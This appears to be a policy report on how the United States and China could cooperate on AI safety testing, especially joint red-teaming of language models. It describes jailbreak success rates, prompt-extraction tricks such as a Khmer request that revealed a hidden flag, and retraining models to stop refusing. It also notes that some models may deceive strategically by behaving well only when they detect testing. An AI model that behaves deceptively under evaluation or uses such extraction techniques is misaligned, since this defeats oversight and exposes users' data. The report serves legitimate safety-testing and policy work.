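| American AI companies | Include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | Include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | Reviewers include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |

The clearest change between the two Singapore meetings is that Chinese companies joined the second. A Huawei employee contributed to the same text as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two months after NeurIPS briefly shut out Huawei's researchers. Neither list of contributors includes anyone from a US federal agency, but the 2026 list includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry.

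China also nominated a panel member for the 2026 international report, but the United States did not. Bucknall and colleagues had counted both among the 30 countries behind the 2024 interim edition. Still, at least ten of the 2026 report's 33 writers were at American institutions, and only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, was at a Chinese one. The United Nations has since set up its own panel, which has members from both countries and issued a preliminary report in July (Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 2026).

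Some of the Chinese participants are influential at home. Xue Lan of Tsinghua helped organise both Singapore meetings, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Dawn Song, who helped launch the 2018 joint contest, also helped organise both meetings.

Contributing to such a text takes little trust. The Singapore writers started from published work, including the international report, then sent a draft to the participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. Nobody had to show unpublished results or let a rival test a model.

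The 2025 text sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. Casper and Mindermann added society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also asked for safety tests in many languages, better threat models for cyberattacks, shared reporting of incidents, and hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

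### Is it only what nobody disputes?

Much of this is uncontroversial. Both Singapore texts exclude research on AI policy, so they avoid the subjects that most divide the two governments, such as export controls. It is also easy to support better threat models when nobody has to reveal what they fear. The priorities don't commit anyone to fund work on a problem or share the results.

Some passages of the 2026 text were probably harder to accept. It estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, links open-weight models to many cases of misuse, and says their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models, and an Alibaba employee was among the contributors. The text also warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

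But the writers aimed to record broad agreement, so a contributor may have objected to any of these sentences and still be listed. Readers would learn more if the organisers asked everyone to vote on each important claim and published the results by country. An anonymous vote would also let people disagree with their own government or employer, though in a small national group colleagues might guess who did.

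The text is also vague about how rivals would cooperate. It lists certain risk evaluations among the areas where cooperation could benefit everyone and cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, although they had judged evaluations to be one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Researchers from both countries can easily agree that better tests would help everyone without agreeing on whose models the other side may test or who would see the results.

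## What would a joint red-teaming exercise add, and what would it need?

In a joint red-teaming exercise, testers from both countries would attack the same AI model under an agreed plan and share at least some of their findings with each other. They would have to agree on whose model to test and who sees the results, which the Singapore texts left open.

### Who proposes what

Many people want the United States and China to cooperate on red teaming, but few propose joint exercises. The clearest proposal is in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Castro suggests that researchers jointly probe advanced models for ways to misuse them, under an academic or multilateral framework with strict protection for intellectual property.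 He thinks this requires only technical competence and coordination, not trust. But a developer who lets in visitors from a rival country has to trust them to be discreet, which is why Castro has to ask for the protections.

Knight and Singer (2026) propose a more cautious plan in their Foreign Affairs essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. The two countries would discuss how to set up tests and extend them to more threats, for example by having language models do some of the attacking. The plan includes *wet-lab proxy studies*, which measure whether people do better at laboratory work with a model's help than with published literature alone. The two sides could compare their laboratory security and the harmless experiments they choose to stand in for dangerous ones. As in Singer's own commentary, each side would keep its prompts and specialist knowledge to itself.

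Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar distinction in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026). She supports exchanges on red teaming and testing methods, as well as common formats for evaluations. But she rejects treating one country's test results as an international standard, and she doesn't want safety used as a pretext for audits of a model's weights, training data or core engineering.

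The Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that government experts meet regularly to exchange views on testing protocols and red teaming, without bargaining. It would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, since Triolo calls that idea "politically radioactive". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos.

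Only Castro clearly proposes that the two countries test models together. The others want them to share methods, which is much easier. An American tester can explain to Chinese colleagues how her team divides up its work without showing them any tests. If they test a model together, they will also see which of her prompts work.

A third possibility is to run exercises that need no model. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested "joint or parallel scenario exercises", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). These could resemble the war games that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have already played.

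No official text shows that the governments have agreed to joint red teaming. Their September statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a dialogue and an incident channel but do not mention testing. In November, Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) refers to a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of dangerous capabilities, but called for a working group to find out what the proposal meant. Even the incident channel was not yet working just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

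### What two teams learn from the same model

Two competent teams can get very different results from one model. Suppose that each attempt at an attack has a 5% chance of success. A team that counts successful attempts will report a failure rate of about 5%. Another team makes 100 attempts and counts the model as broken if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

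$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

Both reports are correct, and exchanging documents would probably explain the difference. But if one team gives up on a line of questioning after three refusals while the other rephrases the request 20 times, neither may think to write this down, though they would notice it if they watched each other work.

Two teams can also estimate how much both of them have missed. Ecologists do this with fish: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If the American team finds $a$ weaknesses, the Chinese team finds $c$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

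$$N\approx\frac{a\,c}{m}$$

In an invented example, the Americans find 40 weaknesses and the Chinese find 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 100, of which the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. If they had 24 in common, the estimated total would be 50, and about 4 would remain.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Usually some are much easier, so both teams find those and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate can come out too high if one team works in English and the other in Chinese, because they will find few of the same weaknesses even if together they have found nearly all the weaknesses there are.

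This method needs little trust, since a neutral host could count the matches without showing either team the other's list. A contest organiser could do the same calculation with two teams' entries, but contestants have no reason to submit weaknesses that earn no points. In a joint exercise, the teams can agree to report every weakness they find, although the host can't tell whether they have done so.

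### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the two countries should aim lower. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The two would exchange limited information about new threats and about ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. Governments would handle the more sensitive exchanges, and the rest would take place in Track II dialogues.

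Sheehan wants this contact to make both countries' systems safer and to show each side what the other is doing. Like the memos the Brookings–Tsinghua teams exchanged, it could give leaders less reason to assume their rival is rushing.

His rule for what to share is that the gain in safety should far outweigh the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. One way to read these figures is that the danger is proportional to what the model can do and to how often its safeguards fail. The technique would then change the danger by a factor of

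$$1.02\times 0.75=0.765$$

which is a reduction of about 23%. In practice nobody can measure a technique's effects so precisely before sharing it. The hardest cases are tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, because working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to create it. If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan would limit the conversation to broad approaches.

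Each side could learn from the other. Technical research on the safety of frontier models is more established in the United States. China has four years' experience of detailed AI regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how Chinese regulators work, though he doesn't want it to copy rules that conflict with free speech. He also thinks Chinese researchers may make some of the next discoveries in safety.

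Sheehan thinks a long technical discussion often makes it obvious whether officials have worked on a risk, so the approach doesn't depend on believing what they say. He admits this doesn't guarantee they will act. He also rules out trading safety measures for looser chip controls, since a government that tests its models only as a concession will probably do it badly.

A great advantage of working in parallel is that it can continue after a political break, because each country has its own testers. The weakness, as with any exchange of practices, is that neither side sees whether the other does what it describes. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

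It also allows a compromise in which two teams test the same model separately and then compare results. America and its allies have mostly done joint testing this way.

### How allied institutes test together

In April 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to carry out at least one joint safety test, The Verge reported in *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. That December their AI safety institutes published results from their pre-release tests of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The institutes examined its abilities in cyberattacks, biology and software development, and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the American institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity problems, while the best of the earlier models solved 35%.

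The institutes warned that these findings were preliminary. They had little time, and a tester with more time might have elicited more from the model. Although the two countries are close allies and the developer had consented, the institutes did much of the work separately, each running its own set of tests.

An international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 without China, an exclusion that MacCarthy and Schonander call unfortunate. In the network's pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts not in a document it had been given. A larger group of institutes then tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin. They found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and that people still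 had to check automated judges' verdicts.

In a further exercise on AI agents, the institutes focused mainly on how to run such tests and less on how the models scored. This is a sensible priority for rivals too, because two governments that can't yet reproduce each other's results have little reason to argue about which country's model is safer.

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China still does not belong to it, but its members have watched Chinese participants test AI systems in Singapore.

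### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran its first AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the Chinese partner. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries took part on 5 November 2024, looking for cultural bias in four language models. Two of the models were American (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1), one was Canadian (from Cohere), and one was Singaporean (SEA-LION).

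Most of the joint work took place before the testing began. As IMDA describes it, the partner institutes chose specialists in fields like linguistics and sociology, who met online and identified the three most important kinds of bias in each country. They were deciding together which harms to look for, which is part of joint threat modelling. Bias was a safe subject to start with, because a country can say which stereotypes offend its people without revealing a military weakness.

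On the day, the organisers told the experts to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. In half a day they elicited 1,335 biased answers, 86.1% of them with a single message. Questions about flattering traits worked particularly well. A model that might have refused to name the poorest Chinese city would readily name the richest. Messages in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for the rest. This suggests weaker safeguards outside English, but some experts may have been better at finding bias in their own language. IMDA treats the figures as indicative only.

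Deciding what counted as bias required judgement, so the organisers wrote a guide for the people who labelled the answers. They also recommend adapting the threshold for harm to each country's expectations. An online round followed from 9 to 20 December, with more than 300 participants from seven of the nine countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*.

China took part again in 2026, this time with Concordia AI as its partner institute. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. They tried to make AI applications leak data in a capture-the-flag contest with seven challenges. The organisers built simulated applications for the contest, and participants scored by extracting a secret "flag" from each.

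Participants easily extracted secrets from some applications. One participant writing in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract a secret, but the same application revealed it at once when asked in Khmer whether it knew any special words. One person's experience can't show how common such gaps are, but it shows why testing safety only in English may be misleading.

The United States was not on either year's list of countries, so these were not US–China exercises. But in 2024 Chinese experts helped to define the risks and then tested a closed American model, at an event that an American organisation helped to run. A neutral host and a harmless subject made that possible. The challenges also awarded points for successful attacks, so a joint exercise can also be a competition. The partners can choose the problem together and let their experts compete to solve it.

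### Two measurements of one explosion

The United States and the Soviet Union once did something similar with nuclear explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed about how to check compliance. The Soviets preferred to record seismic waves at a distance. The Reagan administration wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

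In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. Soviet scientists brought their equipment to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and Americans took theirs to Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. Each side could compare its readings with the host's for the same explosion. Instruments so close to a bomb could have picked up clues to its design, so the two sides had to agree in detail on what the visitors could install and record. In 1990 they signed new verification rules, and the treaty came into force that December.

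The experiment gave both governments evidence about the method before either had to rely on it. A joint red-teaming exercise could do the same for AI tests, with an open-weight model in place of the bomb. Both countries would test the same model and find out why their results differed.

The comparison has limits because a model's measured danger depends on how hard and how skilfully people try to bring it out, whereas an explosion has one yield that a good instrument will measure whatever the bomb's owner wants. As in a contest, a team could hold back its best techniques, which would make the model look safer than it is.

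### From the public interface to the developer's staff

How much a tester can find out depends on the access the developer provides. The next table lists kinds of access from least to most intrusive.

| Access | What testers can learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether the product refuses harmful requests | Little more than with any customer, though many answers could help someone copy the model |
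| The interface with filters switched off | What the model can do, and how much the filters prevent | Dangerous answers, and disclosure of how capable the model is |
| Word probabilities and hidden reasoning | How close the model came to a bad answer, and perhaps whether it noticed the test | Much better material for distillation |
| Weights | What the model does after retraining, and what happens inside it | A permanent copy in the rival's hands |
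| Logs | How people have really misused the model, and what the developer missed | Customers' private data and gaps in security |
| Staff | Why the developer made its choices, and which ideas failed | Trade secrets, and approaches from foreign intelligence services |

The public interface is enough to test a product but not to find rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a team that makes 500 tries has a 95% chance of seeing none. A service that receives 10 million such requests would still give about 1,000 dangerous answers. Testers who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible word can sometimes estimate this small risk without waiting for the failure to occur.

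With the filters off, testers can check whether the model is capable of something dangerous separately from whether the product would allow it, which an ordinary customer can't do.

Access to a model's weights allows the most thorough technical tests. Testers can retrain the model to stop refusing requests or look for a hidden backdoor. But a developer can't take back a copy of the weights the way it can close a tester's account. Visiting testers could instead run their tests on the developer's own computers under supervision, which would prevent copying but require them to trust the developer to load the right model.

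Testers can learn from logs and staff what happened before the test. A model may perform well in a test even though its developer missed a serious misuse last month, which only the records or the people involved would reveal. Interviews also pass on tacit knowledge in both directions, since a visitor's questions show what the visitor already knows.

Knight and Singer would rule out methods that require access to a model's inner workings, because these could strengthen a rival. They would limit cooperation on safeguards to external tools such as content filters and restrictions on use. Cai rules out audits of weights because she fears intrusive inspection by the United States. Both positions would confine an early exercise mostly to the first two rows of the table, and many American officials would object to the second row.

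This restriction would make deceptive models harder to catch. Knight and Singer report that the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in 2025 and found warning signs that several would deceive people strategically. A model that can detect when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, could pass any exercise based only on its answers. To catch it, testers would probably need to read its hidden reasoning or examine its weights.

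### Why Americans can test Chinese models without asking

The table describes what a developer chooses to allow, but the developer of an open-weight model has already made the weights public. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers of very capable open-weight models. An American laboratory can study these models for months without telling China.

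The US government did this with DeepSeek, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre published an evaluation comparing several of the company's models with American ones. According to Knight and Singer's summary, DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

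Those are large differences, and anyone who builds a product on R1-0528 should take them seriously. But downloaded weights come without external filters, so if the American systems had theirs on, part of the gap comes from the filters rather than the models. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a product, but less fair for judging how carefully each country's developers train their models.

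In a joint exercise, both sides could have settled this in advance by agreeing to test every model with and without filters. DeepSeek's engineers could also have questioned the method before publication. Instead, one government chose the tests, ran them and announced that its own country's models had done better. Cai objects to this kind of arrangement, writing that China can't accept "unilateral testing results" as international standards.

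Chinese testers can download some American models too, such as Llama, but not the most advanced ones. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries most about an American laboratory rushing out a model that nobody can control. If so, China can't get the models it most wants to examine.

This leaves China with little to offer in a simple exchange of access, because it has already given away most of what the Americans would want. It could still offer unreleased models, records of misuse on Chinese services, and skilled testers who are fluent in Chinese. The United States might gain most from the testers. The experience in Singapore suggests that people testing in their own language find failures that English speakers miss, and American companies have many Chinese-speaking users outside China.

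### Who would run it?

Neither government has an obvious team to send. In the United States, at least nine agencies and offices help oversee frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or discussing risk with a rival, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China divides the work among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. An American tester might therefore agree on a plan with one ministry and find that another has to approve it.

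Funding for testing is also short. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. China still has no specialised central testing body. A joint exercise would compete with domestic testing for the same few experts.

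Knight and Singer suggest using people outside government who have close ties to it. Chinese participants could come from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab. They also think the British institute could discuss testing with each country separately when US–China relations are bad. But its close ties to American agencies and developers might make it less acceptable to China as the keeper of secret test material. Singapore has already hosted Chinese testers twice.

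Before the first test, the organisers would need written rules on matters such as which model and version to use, whether its filters are on, which subjects are off limits, who may keep the prompts, and how long developers have to fix problems before anyone publishes. As with a joint paper, American lawyers would also have to check the export controls on technical advice. Someone would need the power to stop the exercise if a test produced something dangerous.

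A first exercise could avoid many of these problems. The host might choose one American and one Chinese open-weight model, so that neither country alone was under inspection, and have both teams test them for data leaks in English and Chinese. The teams would work separately for a week and give their findings to the host, who would count the weaknesses both teams had found and estimate how many neither had found. The teams would then meet to go through the weaknesses that only one of them had found. The team that missed a weakness would ask how the other found it, and each government would have to decide beforehand how much its testers could answer.
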